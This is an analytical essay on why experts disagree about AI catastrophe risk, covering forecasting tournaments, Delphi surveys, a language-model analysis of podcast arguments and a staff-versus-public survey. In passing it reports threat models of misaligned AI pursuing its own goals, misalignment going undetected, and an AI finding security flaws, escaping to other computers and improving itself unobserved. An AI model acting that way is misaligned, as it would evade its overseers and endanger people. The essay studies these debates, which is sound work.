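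The strongest divergent crux was whether the five alignment researchers would become less worried. The answer would increase the median pair's disagreement by about 10%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question said the answer would make no difference to them.

With only 11 people in each group, chance could have produced many of these rankings. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this by drawing new groups of 11 at random from the participants, allowing repeats. The concerned group's top few questions kept their places. For the sceptics, the question about superforecasters ranked above each of the others in about 75% of the new samples, but the order of most of the rest was mainly noise.

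### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups agreed far more about the distant future. Both thought AI would probably outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group, so the sceptics were not dismissing AI as hype.

At one participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI. The set included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in human well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale, on which the median country had recently scored 5.7. These are the median estimates of when one of these outcomes would happen:

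| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Over the thousand years, the concerned group saw a 40% chance of disaster and the sceptics saw a 30% chance. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. Sceptics who explained this long delay said that the last few per cent of tasks might be very hard to automate, that robots would lag behind software, and that people might choose not to use powerful AI widely. The median sceptic gave this last possibility a 20% chance by 2100, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

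The groups seem to have had different disasters in mind, at least for this century, when they put the total chance of "bad outcomes" at 30% and 40%. The concerned group's medians for three kinds of extinction by 2100 add up to 15.5%, and the sceptics' to about 0.06%. But the sceptics gave a higher probability to very low well-being without extinction or a population collapse, at 6.5% compared with the concerned group's 3%. They were also twice as worried as the concerned group about people using AI to do great harm, for instance by creating a worldwide surveillance state. Like a single p(doom), a single total for "bad outcomes" hides these differences.

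Still, the survey identified where much of the disagreement lay. The groups agreed that very capable AI was coming, but differed on how soon it would surpass people in everything that matters, how often it would develop goals that led it to kill people, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

### Long arguments and trusted people

Some of the disagreement had little to do with AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that a species which has survived for hundreds of thousands of years would be gone by 2100. The concerned group doubted instead that humans could keep living safely beside something much more intelligent, because many large mammals went extinct on most continents after humans arrived.

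The groups also built their arguments in opposite directions. Sceptics listed what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed what would have to go right for it to survive. One participant, Teshi, called these styles "default-success" and "default-failure". The direction of the argument affects the estimate, so part of the gap between the groups may come from which list a person starts with. The organisers could have tested this easily by asking each group to fill in the other's list.

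Sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments in general, and some compared the case for AI risk to the fears that computers would fail in the year 2000. The concerned group thought that past cases were a poor guide to something so new. Rosenberg and colleagues say they don't know why people differ in this way, but suggest that training, personality and social pressure may all contribute. They noticed that sceptics were better at meeting deadlines and answering email, which may reflect a difference in personality.

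The difference is clearest in whom people trusted. Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If someone whose judgement you trust becomes much less worried, they have probably seen something that would persuade you too, so choosing this question needn't mean following the crowd. But participants didn't think this reasoning applied to the other side's experts. Gus, a sceptic, said that the alignment researchers seemed to think very differently, so a change in their views might not be a reason to change one's own. If the disagreement were only about facts, news that well-informed opponents had changed their minds would probably be useful evidence.

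### Inconsistent answers

For each possible crux, the organisers checked that a participant's estimate of the overall chance of catastrophe was at least the chance of the event multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it happened. They asked participants who broke this rule to revise their answers. Of 647 sets of answers, six were still incoherent after revision. The organisers dropped these and seven more that implied a catastrophe was impossible or certain if the event didn't happen. The 13 sets are only 2% of the total, but we would learn more about how people think from the number of errors before revision, which the report doesn't give. The check is also easy to pass, because anyone who says that an event would make no difference passes automatically. That was the median sceptic's answer for nearly half the questions.

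The participants' own explanations are better evidence that breaking up a question can expose a conflict in someone's views. One sceptic put the risk at 0.000001% but realised they had about a 50% chance of raising this estimate within seven years and almost no chance of lowering it. Someone who expects to raise an estimate should raise it already, so the sceptic increased it tenfold, and later tenfold again. Another sceptic had estimated 0.2% directly, but their answers to Carlsmith's chain of premises, which leads to roughly the same event, gave a figure about a hundred times lower. They admitted rounding up, partly because they disliked forecasting 0%, and halved the direct estimate. Neither sceptic's changes did much to close the gap between the groups.

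Other inconsistencies went uncorrected. One question was about the risk of existential catastrophe if two increasingly deadly AI disasters occurred by 2030. When concerned participants had ten minutes to answer, their median estimate was 37%, above the 25% they started with. When they had an hour for a similar question, it was 17%, so the same kind of disaster now lowered their estimate instead of raising it. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

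Concerned participants also tended to say that new AI policies would barely change their estimates. But several lowered their estimates substantially when governments started paying attention to AI that spring. If people can't predict their own reactions over two months, their predictions about what would change their minds by 2030 may be unreliable too.

### Does the design explain the result?

The organisers chose people for holding opposite views, and the sceptics had already taken part in months of argument in 2022 without their estimates going above 1%. People chosen this way are likely to be hard to persuade. The selection also left out people with intermediate views, since the median AI expert in the tournament had put extinction at 3% and would have belonged in neither group. The project can therefore show how two distant camps argue, but not how much a typical researcher would learn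 from the exercise.

Unequal effort is a more limited problem. The sceptics put in more than twice as many hours as the concerned participants, and had extra reading and sessions with experts. That makes it hard to argue that they stayed sceptical because nobody had explained the danger to them. The concerned participants' views were tested less, because the organisers gave them no comparable course in the case for scepticism.

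The definition of catastrophe was very narrow. It covered only human extinction or a world in which the population stayed below one million, or the economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. AI that took power permanently but kept billions of people alive would not count. A looser definition would probably have raised both groups' estimates, but it wouldn't necessarily have narrowed the gap between them. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the two groups' medians were 32% and 1%.

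The conditional estimates are also fragile, because the organisers had to calculate the risk without each event from participants' other answers. A participant might put the overall risk at 25% and the chance of some event at 80%. If they also put the risk given that event at 25%, the implied risk without it is 25%. If they say 28% instead, the implied risk without the event drops to 13%. A three-point difference, well within the error of a ten-minute guess, can therefore make an irrelevant question seem important.

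Nobody estimated the risk after several surprising events at once, so the project's results don't rule out the groups converging over the next few years. They show only that the answer to any single question tested was unlikely to bring the groups together. That still weakens the idea that the two camps would agree if they could resolve one well-chosen question.

### Less formal attempts

In late 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a series of long written conversations between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works there, and other researchers, including Paul Christiano and Richard Ngo. The conversations had no questionnaire or scoring. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether AI would improve smoothly or in sudden leaps, but they struggled to find a near-term event on which their views differed. They eventually settled on whether an AI could win a gold medal at the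 International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of about 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%.

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Because Yudkowsky had given this about twice the probability Christiano had, an observer should roughly double the odds that Yudkowsky's view is right rather than Christiano's. That is a modest update after nearly four years of waiting, which suggests that the 2023 participants weren't unusually bad at finding cruxes.

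*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* tried a different approach in November 2025, with a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk* about what they agreed on. The two sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until much stronger systems arrived, and that such systems would not be normal at all if companies built and deployed them soon. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether and when those systems will arrive. The two sides also agreed that alignment was unsolved, that people shouldn't let AI control critical systems, and that governments needed to know more about what AI companies were doing.

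None of this required either side to change a probability. One of the sceptics in the 2023 project similarly argued that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance. For someone who thinks this, the probability the two groups disagreed on isn't a crux for policy.

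## Delphi studies of AI risk

A *Delphi study* is a survey in several rounds in which anonymous experts see the group's answers and may revise their own. Unlike the forecasters in the 2023 project, the experts don't argue with each other directly, so organisers can include far more people and nobody has to contradict a famous colleague in public. The most detailed Delphi study of AI risk so far asked 272 experts about 24 separate risks, so it is a good test of whether rating risks one at a time shows why experts disagree.

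### How the method works

1. The organisers choose a panel and write the questions.
2. Each expert answers alone, usually giving reasons as well as numbers.
3. The organisers summarise the answers, for example as a median or a histogram, and remove the names from the reasons.
4. Everyone sees the summary and either revises their answers or keeps them.
5. The organisers repeat the last two steps until the answers settle or the planned rounds run out.

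Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that then worked mainly for the US Air Force. They described an early trial in *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963). Seven experts took the role of a Soviet planner and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions production by a set amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five questionnaires, the highest answer was about twice the lowest.

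That is impressive convergence, but nobody could check whether the experts had converged on the right number.

### Better judgement or conformity?

Researchers have tested the method on questions with known answers. In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed these experiments. In 12 comparisons, Delphi groups were more accurate than the simple average of answers people gave separately. They were less accurate in two and tied in two. Many participants were students answering general-knowledge questions, so the results may not carry over to experts forecasting something unprecedented.

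People also move towards the group's reported view when the report is false. Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant showed this in *The Delphi Technique* (1971), a study of goals for a school of education. Participants had given one goal a low rating, but the researchers told them the group had rated it highly. In the next round, participants rated it well above average. Anonymity removes the pressure to please a particular person, but participants can still see what the majority thinks.

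The kind of feedback panellists receive seems to affect how they revise their forecasts. In an experiment published in 1996, Rowe and Wright found that people who saw one another's reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw only numbers, but their changes were more likely to be improvements. A narrower spread is therefore weak evidence of better judgement unless we know why people changed their forecasts. A Delphi study of AI risk could test the effect of feedback by showing half the panel only the reasons and the other half only a histogram of the forecasts.

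### The policy Delphi

Murray Turoff proposed the *policy Delphi* in *The Design of a Policy Delphi* (1970). Its organisers look for the strongest opposing positions on a question and the reasons behind them, and leave the decision to somebody else. In a conventional Delphi study, by contrast, the organisers treat disagreement as something that further rounds might remove.

Participants rate each proposal separately for how desirable and how feasible it is. They also rate how important each issue is and how confident they are in the arguments. Turoff left out the neutral answer, so participants have to lean one way or say they can't judge. If the answers form two clusters, the organisers use the next round to ask what separates them.

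Suppose experts are asked whether governments should license the training of the most powerful AI models. One opposes licensing because it would entrench the largest companies. Another would welcome it but thinks no government could enforce it. An ordinary poll would count both as opponents, but in a policy Delphi they would give different answers about desirability. Only the second expert would change their mind after seeing a convincing enforcement plan.

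### Earlier Delphi studies of AI

Helmer and Theodore Gordon applied the Delphi method to automation in RAND's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). They asked a panel when a machine would understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. The median answer was around 1990, which was much too early.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues later used a Delphi study, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), to ask experts which questions and methods forecasters should prioritize. The panel's top choices included how to check forecasts whose outcomes are only partly known, how to make forecasts useful for decisions, and how good existing measures of AI performance are. The study produced a research agenda, so it offers little evidence about why people disagree on the risk itself.

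Delphi studies of AI governance are still rare. In one, researchers ran a two-round policy Delphi, Turoff's version of the method, with 29 European experts. They chose it because they thought exploring conflicts between policy views suited such a fast-moving field better than seeking consensus.

### 272 experts and 24 risks

The larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), came from the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 (79%) completed all three.

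The 24 risks range from toxic content to AI that pursues its own goals. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, eight or nine each on average. The number of experts who rated each risk ranged from 34 (for environmental harm) to 163 (for lack of transparency). For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

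An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm in another area, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. This threshold is much lower than the one for existential catastrophe. According to the instructions MIT FutureTech published with a chart of the results, experts had to use the highest level that any kind of harm reached, so a risk could be catastrophic for its financial losses alone.

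Experts answered for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. These are some of the average probabilities of a catastrophic outcome:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
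| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks were at 10% or more. With pragmatic mitigations, all 24 were still above 5%, and five were above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

The experts answered about a different scenario in each column, so the drop between the columns doesn't mean they changed their minds. They may have imagined different policies, because the description of the mitigations was deliberately brief. One participant wondered how much of the drop came from a habit of subtracting a round number such as 5 or 10.

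### How much did the experts come to agree?

Saeri and colleagues don't report how far the ratings moved from one round to the next, which makes it hard to judge what the Delphi procedure added. The survey also filled in each person's earlier answers automatically, which saved time but made leaving them unchanged the easiest option. Even stable ratings therefore wouldn't prove that people had reconsidered their views.

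The written comments show that some experts reconsidered. One raised their rating of education's vulnerability to groups of interacting AI systems from "minimally" to "highly" after reading other people's arguments. Others kept their views, including one who insisted that regulators had minimal responsibility for AI-enabled fraud and compared them to judges, whom nobody blames for the crimes they try. The researchers selected these comments as illustrations, so we can't use them to count how many experts changed their minds.

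Experts still disagreed widely, at least about catastrophic outcomes. For dangerous capabilities, the average estimated probability was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval measures uncertainty about the average rather than the range of opinion, but if about 100 to 120 people answered, its width implies a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points. Because probabilities can't go below zero, a spread that large around 21.5% means many experts must have given low figures while a minority gave very high ones. Saeri and colleagues also report that experts diverged sharply on how likely the worst outcomes were.

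Agreement was stronger on who is vulnerable to the risks and who should deal with them. For these questions, consensus meant that at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and most experts chose the median itself. Experts reached consensus on 81% of the pairings of a risk and a group of people that they rated "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those they rated "moderately vulnerable". Part of this difference comes from the scale itself, because a median of 5 requires about half the panel to choose 5, while a median of 3 can come from answers spread across the whole range.

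The ranking of the risks is also less firm than it looks. The five most severe risks had nearly equal average severity scores, between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that the score weights each level of harm by its probability. Someone certain that a risk will cause substantial harm therefore gives it a 3, as does someone who assigns negligible and catastrophic harm a 50% chance each. Those two people would probably want very different policies.

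The order was different when all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it was 20th by severity. No more than 27% of the experts picked any single risk.

### Are the figures coherent?

Saeri and colleagues warn that they didn't assess the chance of at least one catastrophe and that the outcomes are probably correlated. Still, anyone who accepts all the separate figures is limited in what they can consistently believe about that chance.

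With pragmatic mitigations, five risks are above 10% and the other 19 are above 5%. If the risks were independent, the chance that at least one would turn out catastrophic by 2030 would be at least

1 − 0.9⁵ × 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 78%

Under business as usual, the same method gives at least 89%. If the catastrophes instead all happened together or not at all, the chance of at least one would be no higher than the largest single figure, which is 12% with mitigations and 21.5% without. A government therefore can't tell from the published averages whether a catastrophe is unlikely or almost certain.

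The low end of that range has a price, though. Whatever the correlations, the expected number of risks that turn out catastrophic with mitigations is at least

5 × 0.10 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.45

If there were only a 12% chance of any catastrophe, each one that happened would have to count under at least 12 headings on average, because 1.45 / 0.12 ≈ 12. If a state rushed out an AI system that helped someone design a biological weapon, the resulting pandemic could count under four headings: weapons, dangerous capabilities, competition and governance failure. It is harder to imagine a catastrophe that counts under 12, especially as the list includes toxic content and environmental harm. Someone who accepts the 24 figures should probably put the chance of at least one catastrophe well above 12%, but how far above depends on the overlap, which the survey didn't measure.

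The categories overlap, which also makes individual figures hard to interpret. The definition of "dangerous capabilities" that experts saw covers mass harm from malicious people, misaligned AI and technical failure. Suppose it therefore includes every catastrophe from weapons (21.0%) and from AI pursuing its own goals (about 17%). Those two risks would have to overlap by at least 16.5 percentage points to fit within the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. Nearly every catastrophe caused by misaligned AI would then also have to be one in which people used AI as a weapon. It is more likely that experts drew the boundaries differently, or that the two groups of raters had different views.

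This doesn't show that any individual was inconsistent, because different people rated different risks. The panel also might not have said 78% if asked directly. As with other group averages, averaging the answers for each risk before calculating the total can give a misleading result. Suppose four-fifths of a panel put each of 24 independent risks at 1%, and the rest put each at 26%. The average for every risk is 6%, which implies a 77% chance of at least one catastrophe. But most of the panel would put that chance at 21%, and the average of everyone's own totals would be 37%.

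The researchers could have settled most of this by also asking each expert for the chance of at least one catastrophe from any of the 24 risks, and comparing the answer with that expert's separate ratings.

### What counted as a catastrophe?

The comments show that experts were estimating the probability of different things. Several thought the catastrophic level had already been reached. One argued that AI-assisted fraud already costs more than $20 billion a year and treated that figure as the catastrophic threshold, presumably because it adds up to $100 billion over five years. An expert who pictured a single disaster costing $100 billion would have given a much lower probability, even if they agreed about the amount of fraud.

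Another expert pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, the lost wages would count as a catastrophe, even if society was flourishing overall. A third asked whether harm meant the total damage AI does or the damage compared with a world without it. A biased medical algorithm might cause deaths but still be better than the test patients would otherwise get.

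Experts also differed about which risk a harm should be attributed to. One put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from governance failure at 40%, reasoning that weak governance leads to racing and unsafe deployment. Another gave lack of transparency a low rating because they thought its consequences belonged under other risks. These two experts could agree about every event likely to happen by 2030 and still give very different ratings, because only the first counts harms that a risk causes indirectly.

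The panel's estimates are difficult to compare with other forecasts. Saeri and colleagues note that the forecasting tournaments they looked at put catastrophe from AI by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but those forecasters were considering far larger disasters than the panel was, such as 800 million deaths. The panel may also have been unusually worried. Many members chose to take part because they work on AI risk, and each rated the risks closest to their own work. The headline on MIT's summary page, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. The paper more carefully describes the figures as summaries of belief and warns that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across the 10% line.

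The study gives good evidence that this panel considered many different risks serious, and expected that moderate efforts would reduce them but not make them negligible. It doesn't show how likely AI is to cause human extinction, because a $100 billion loss and the end of humanity are in the same category. It also doesn't show which policies would work, because its questions didn't cover particular policies.

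### Ratings and reasons

Separate ratings reveal some disagreements that a single p(doom) would hide, such as whether a participant worries more about cyberattacks or about a few companies gaining too much power. But most of the reasons participants disagree about a particular risk are in the comments.

Experts gave different reasons for how they rated the risk of AI pursuing its own goals. One expected that by 2030 AI could reliably do software tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, and thought misalignment might go undetected until it was too late. Another expected many narrow systems, each causing smaller problems, and so put fewer points on the extremes. A third denied that AI has goals of its own and thought any harm would come from the human values built into it. These experts disagree about whether people will notice misalignment, how many systems will matter and whether AI can have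 its own goals. Readers can't tell which of these questions divided them from their 100 points alone.

The researchers showed participants these arguments, along with an AI-generated summary, and then asked them to rate the same risks again. A policy Delphi would instead use the next round to turn the arguments into separate questions. For example, participants could say whether they expect one dominant system or many, then estimate the chance of catastrophe in each case. Comparing the two estimates would show whether their view of the risk depends on the number of systems.

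Saeri and colleagues suggest adversarial collaboration as a way to resolve the remaining disagreements. That may be too much to hope for, since the 2023 forecasters changed their views so little. But a panel of 200 could anonymously rate the cruxes from the 2023 project. This should rank them more reliably than two groups of 11 could, and the panel could include people with intermediate views.

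## Disagreement about facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values

Once researchers have found a question that divides two people, they also need to know what kind of question it is. If two members of the Delphi panel disagreed only about whether the cost of AI-assisted fraud counts as a catastrophe, more data on the fraud wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, sort the premises of arguments about AI into five kinds. The examples here come from people whose arguments they studied:

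| Kind of premise | What it is about | Example | What could resolve a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | What is or was true | Developers train AI on computers connected to the internet | Evidence |
| Forecast | What will be true | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | Time |
| Causal | What leads to what | Automation widens the gap between rich and poor | Research |
| Definitional | What a word covers | True connection means being deeply understood | Translation between the two meanings |
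| Evaluative | What is good or bad | Contact with real people is better than contact with AI | Negotiation |

These remedies are harder to apply to existential risk than to most subjects. Forecasters will eventually be able to check whether superintelligence emerges gradually, but nobody would be alive to check a forecast of extinction that came true. Researchers also can't yet experiment on systems far more capable than people.

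### From interviews to premises

Koçak and colleagues first released their study in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026. They studied nearly all of the Lex Fridman Podcast's first 493 episodes, released from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast is a series of long interviews, many of them about AI.

Language models did most of the work. DeepSeek and Claude carried out each task separately, then GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final decision. The models worked through these steps:

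1. Summarise what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI.
2. List the guest's conclusions and the premises behind each one, including any the guest left unsaid.
3. Label each premise by kind, and each conclusion by topic and as optimistic, neutral or pessimistic.
4. Pair every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one from a different guest, and ask whether one person could hold both.
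5. If not, find the premises that clash.

The analysis of 364 guest appearances produced 1,943 conclusions. The median chain of reasoning had five premises. Unlike the hand-made maps of the alignment debate, the results cover many people from outside AI safety.

The models find unsaid premises by treating the guest's argument as coherent and identifying what it needs. Yampolskiy, for example, said that guaranteeing permanent safety would be like keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more. This comparison shows the task is hopeless only if nobody has ever managed that with complex software, so the models added this as a premise. They added at least one premise for 76% of conclusions. About 42% of evaluative premises and 40% of definitional ones were unsaid, compared with 9% of factual premises and 5% of forecasts, apparently because people think their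 values and definitions are too obvious to mention.

### LeCun and Yampolskiy, premise by premise

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, whose p(doom) estimates are at opposite ends of the range, both appeared on the same podcast. LeCun concluded that the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable through gradual development and countermeasures. He expects developers to build systems as smart as a cat first and to add guardrails as they go, much as engineers made turbojets safer over decades. He also thinks that if some systems go rogue, people can use good ones against them.

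Yampolskiy concluded that permanently controlling superintelligence is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine. He argued that AI systems will eventually modify themselves, that no method of checking software gives complete certainty, and that an existential catastrophe allows no second chance.

The models found seven *divergences*, or pairs of incompatible claims about the same thing. A *root divergence* doesn't depend on any of the others. A *derivative divergence* would disappear if the two people resolved the root it depends on.

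| Question | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Will AI advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up? | Forecast | Root |
| 2. Can good AI systems stop rogue ones? | Causal | Root |
| 3. Does the history of countermeasures apply to risks that allow no second chance? | Factual | Root |
| 4. Can step-by-step guardrails make AI safe for good? | Causal | Derives from 1 |
| 5. Can developers reliably build in obedience? | Factual | Derives from 1 |
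| 6. Does making AI better also make it easier to control? | Causal | Derives from 1 |
| 7. Is AI safety more like a turbojet or a perpetual motion machine? | Causal | Derives from 1 |

This is a useful summary of a long argument, and it leaves readers with three questions to look into instead of seven. But some of the labels are doubtful. Yampolskiy could accept that AI will advance gradually and still deny that anyone can keep software free of bugs for a century. The disagreement on question 4 would then remain after agreement on question 1, which would make question 4 a root too.

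Questions 2 and 3 may also be a single disagreement, because both set LeCun's claims against Yampolskiy's premise that there is no second chance. LeCun could accept that premise, since it is true of existential catastrophes by definition, but he seems to deny that the first serious failure would be one.

A root divergence isn't necessarily a crux. The dependencies between disagreements come from the models' output, and nobody asked LeCun whether he would worry more if he expected AI to advance suddenly.

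### What divides optimists and pessimists

The podcast guests reached 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The models compared 9,182 pairs of these conclusions, classified 82% of the pairs as contradictory, and identified 12,761 root divergences.

Koçak and colleagues compared the kinds of root divergence with the kinds of premise in the same arguments. If 39% of the premises in two arguments are factual and people are equally likely to clash over any premise, about 39% of their divergences should be factual. In this table, the first percentage in each cell is the share of roots and the one in brackets is the share of premises. The other two columns are for debates about jobs and about human relationships:

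| Kind | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Causal | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Definitional | 4.0% (5.5%) | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.6%) |

On existential risk, forecasts were more than twice as common among the roots as among the premises, while facts were half as common. Two-thirds of the roots were forecasts or causal claims. Optimists tended to argue that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, or that AI will have no urge to dominate because it is designed rather than evolved. The most common pessimistic argument was that a superintelligence with misaligned goals would leave no place for humans.

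The low share of factual disagreement may come partly from the method. The models can record a divergence only if both guests said or implied something about the same point, and most of these guests never spoke to each other. LeCun claimed that language models give no meaningful help with making biological weapons beyond what search engines and libraries offer. Many people would dispute that, but Yampolskiy's argument didn't involve biological weapons, so the models recorded no divergence. In a real debate, each side could challenge the other's facts.

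In the debate about jobs, nearly half of the root disagreements were about forecasts. Much of the argument is about whether technology will keep creating new jobs as it has in the past. The economist Paul Krugman and the investor Kai-Fu Lee disagreed about whether machines were already displacing many workers, which can be checked with statistics, and about whether they soon would, which can only be checked later.

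OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs. They disagreed about the causal questions of whether everyone would share the gains and whether the labour market would recover without help. They also disagreed about values, because Dalio thought harm to many people called for emergency action even if the average person benefited.

In the debate about relationships, only 26% of the optimistic and pessimistic conclusions contradicted each other. Someone who thinks AI companions comfort lonely people can also think companies will exploit those people's attachment. When guests did disagree, values and definitions were more prominent than in the other debates. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes an AI companion, said 80% of its conversations made users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman said he preferred real human interaction.

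Koçak and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about what human connection is worth, and note that Huberman doesn't contest Kuyda's figures. But Huberman was talking about AI personas on dating platforms, in a different episode, so his silence about her figures isn't evidence that he accepts them. This debate also had only 65 optimistic and pessimistic conclusions. The four-percentage-point excess of evaluative roots had a 95% confidence interval from −9 to +17, so it could easily be due to chance.

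### How reliable are the models?

To check the first part of the process, two doctoral students extracted conclusions and premises from 30 of the summaries themselves, then reviewed what the models had extracted from the same summaries. They found nothing invented, and both fully accepted 196 of the 200 chains of reasoning. On an earlier version, at least one of them had been only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains.

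That is good evidence that the models can find the argument in a summary. But models also wrote the summaries, so the students wouldn't have noticed if a summary had left out or distorted something the guest said. The second check reused the same 30 summaries, and a fresh sample would have been a harder test.

The students didn't check the later steps, in which models decide whether two conclusions conflict, what kind of divergence separates them and which divergences are roots. For these steps, Koçak and colleagues report only how often the models agreed with one another. On existential risk, DeepSeek and Claude both found the same conflict 74% of the time. When they did, they agreed on its kind 85% of the time. Both matched the final decision about roots in 73% of cases. But models can agree because they share a mistake. Having people label a few hundred divergences without seeing the models'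 answers would be fairly cheap and would test the study's main result directly.

The researchers did the last step by hand, grouping the 143 causal stories the models had listed across the three debates under 13 underlying questions. Another team might group them differently. For example, LeCun's argument about biological weapons is under the question of how quickly AI will become powerful, but it would fit better under the question about human misuse.

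The choice of podcast limits the results too. Fridman chooses the guests, many of whom are scientists or run technology companies, and people in other fields might argue more about values. Some of the pairs also compare statements made years apart. AI changed a great deal between Dalio's appearance in episode 54 and Altman's in episode 367, for example. Forecasts in such pairs may differ partly because of when each person spoke.

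People's public reasons may not be their real ones. The head of an AI company has a commercial motive for sounding optimistic, and some guests may have reached their conclusions before finding premises to support them. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge this and say they analyse only the reasoning people express. The difference between public and real reasons matters little to a reader judging the arguments, but much more to someone hoping to change a guest's mind.

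### Did the models miss disagreements about values?

If people rarely state their values, a study of what they say could easily count silence as agreement. Koçak and colleagues reply that the models add unsaid values to the arguments, so those values can still show up as divergences. They also point out that the 2023 project with sceptical and concerned forecasters also attributed their disagreement mostly to forecasts and causal beliefs, although its participants had weeks to bring up their values.

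The first reply is only partly convincing, because the models add a value only if they identify the argument as needing one. They added none for LeCun or Yampolskiy, and neither man's argument has any evaluative premises. Koçak and colleagues say that both men consider human extinction unacceptable. This is surely true, but two people who agree on that can still disagree about how much risk is worth taking. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, while LeCun concludes that the risks are manageable. Someone could believe both and would then have to decide how safe AI must be before anyone builds it, which is partly a question of values.

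The second reply has a similar weakness. The 2023 project asked for the probability of a precisely defined catastrophe, which a person's values should affect little. Values could matter more in the last premise of Carlsmith's argument, where he and the superforecasters disagreed sharply about whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

The claim that values are an unusually small source of disagreement on existential risk also depends on the distinction between root and derivative divergences. Evaluative divergences made up 16% of all divergences, almost exactly their share of the premises, but only 11% of the roots. Many disagreements about values are probably derivative, since someone who expects AI to kill everyone will also think it wrong to build it. But the sorting of divergences into root and derivative is one of the judgements that no person checked. The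 results for facts, forecasts and causes are more reliable because they are much the same whether one counts all divergences or only the roots.

Some disagreements are about what counts as a good reason to believe something, and these don't fit the five categories well. The investor Marc Andreessen told Fridman that arguments for existential risk are untestable speculation. Eliezer Yudkowsky described how an AI might find security flaws, escape to other computers and improve itself unobserved. The models classified the main disagreement as factual, but the two men seem to differ about what justifies a belief. Koçak and colleagues accept that their categories don't separate such disputes from the rest. This gap is important because the forecasters in the 2023 project also disagreed about how far to trust long theoretical arguments, and new evidence about AI wouldn't necessarily settle that.

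### The same questions for Anthropic's staff and the public

A survey can avoid some of these problems by asking everyone the same questions at the same time. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared the views of Anthropic's staff with those of American adults. According to a Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults took part in August 2026. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but very different expectations:

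| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Think AI could do four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Say that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

The groups seemed to agree about one causal question. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the correlation was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the two groups differ in their experience of AI rather than in their theories of the labour market. However, the correlation is only indirect evidence of what people think causes unemployment, and people within each group may still disagree about the causes.

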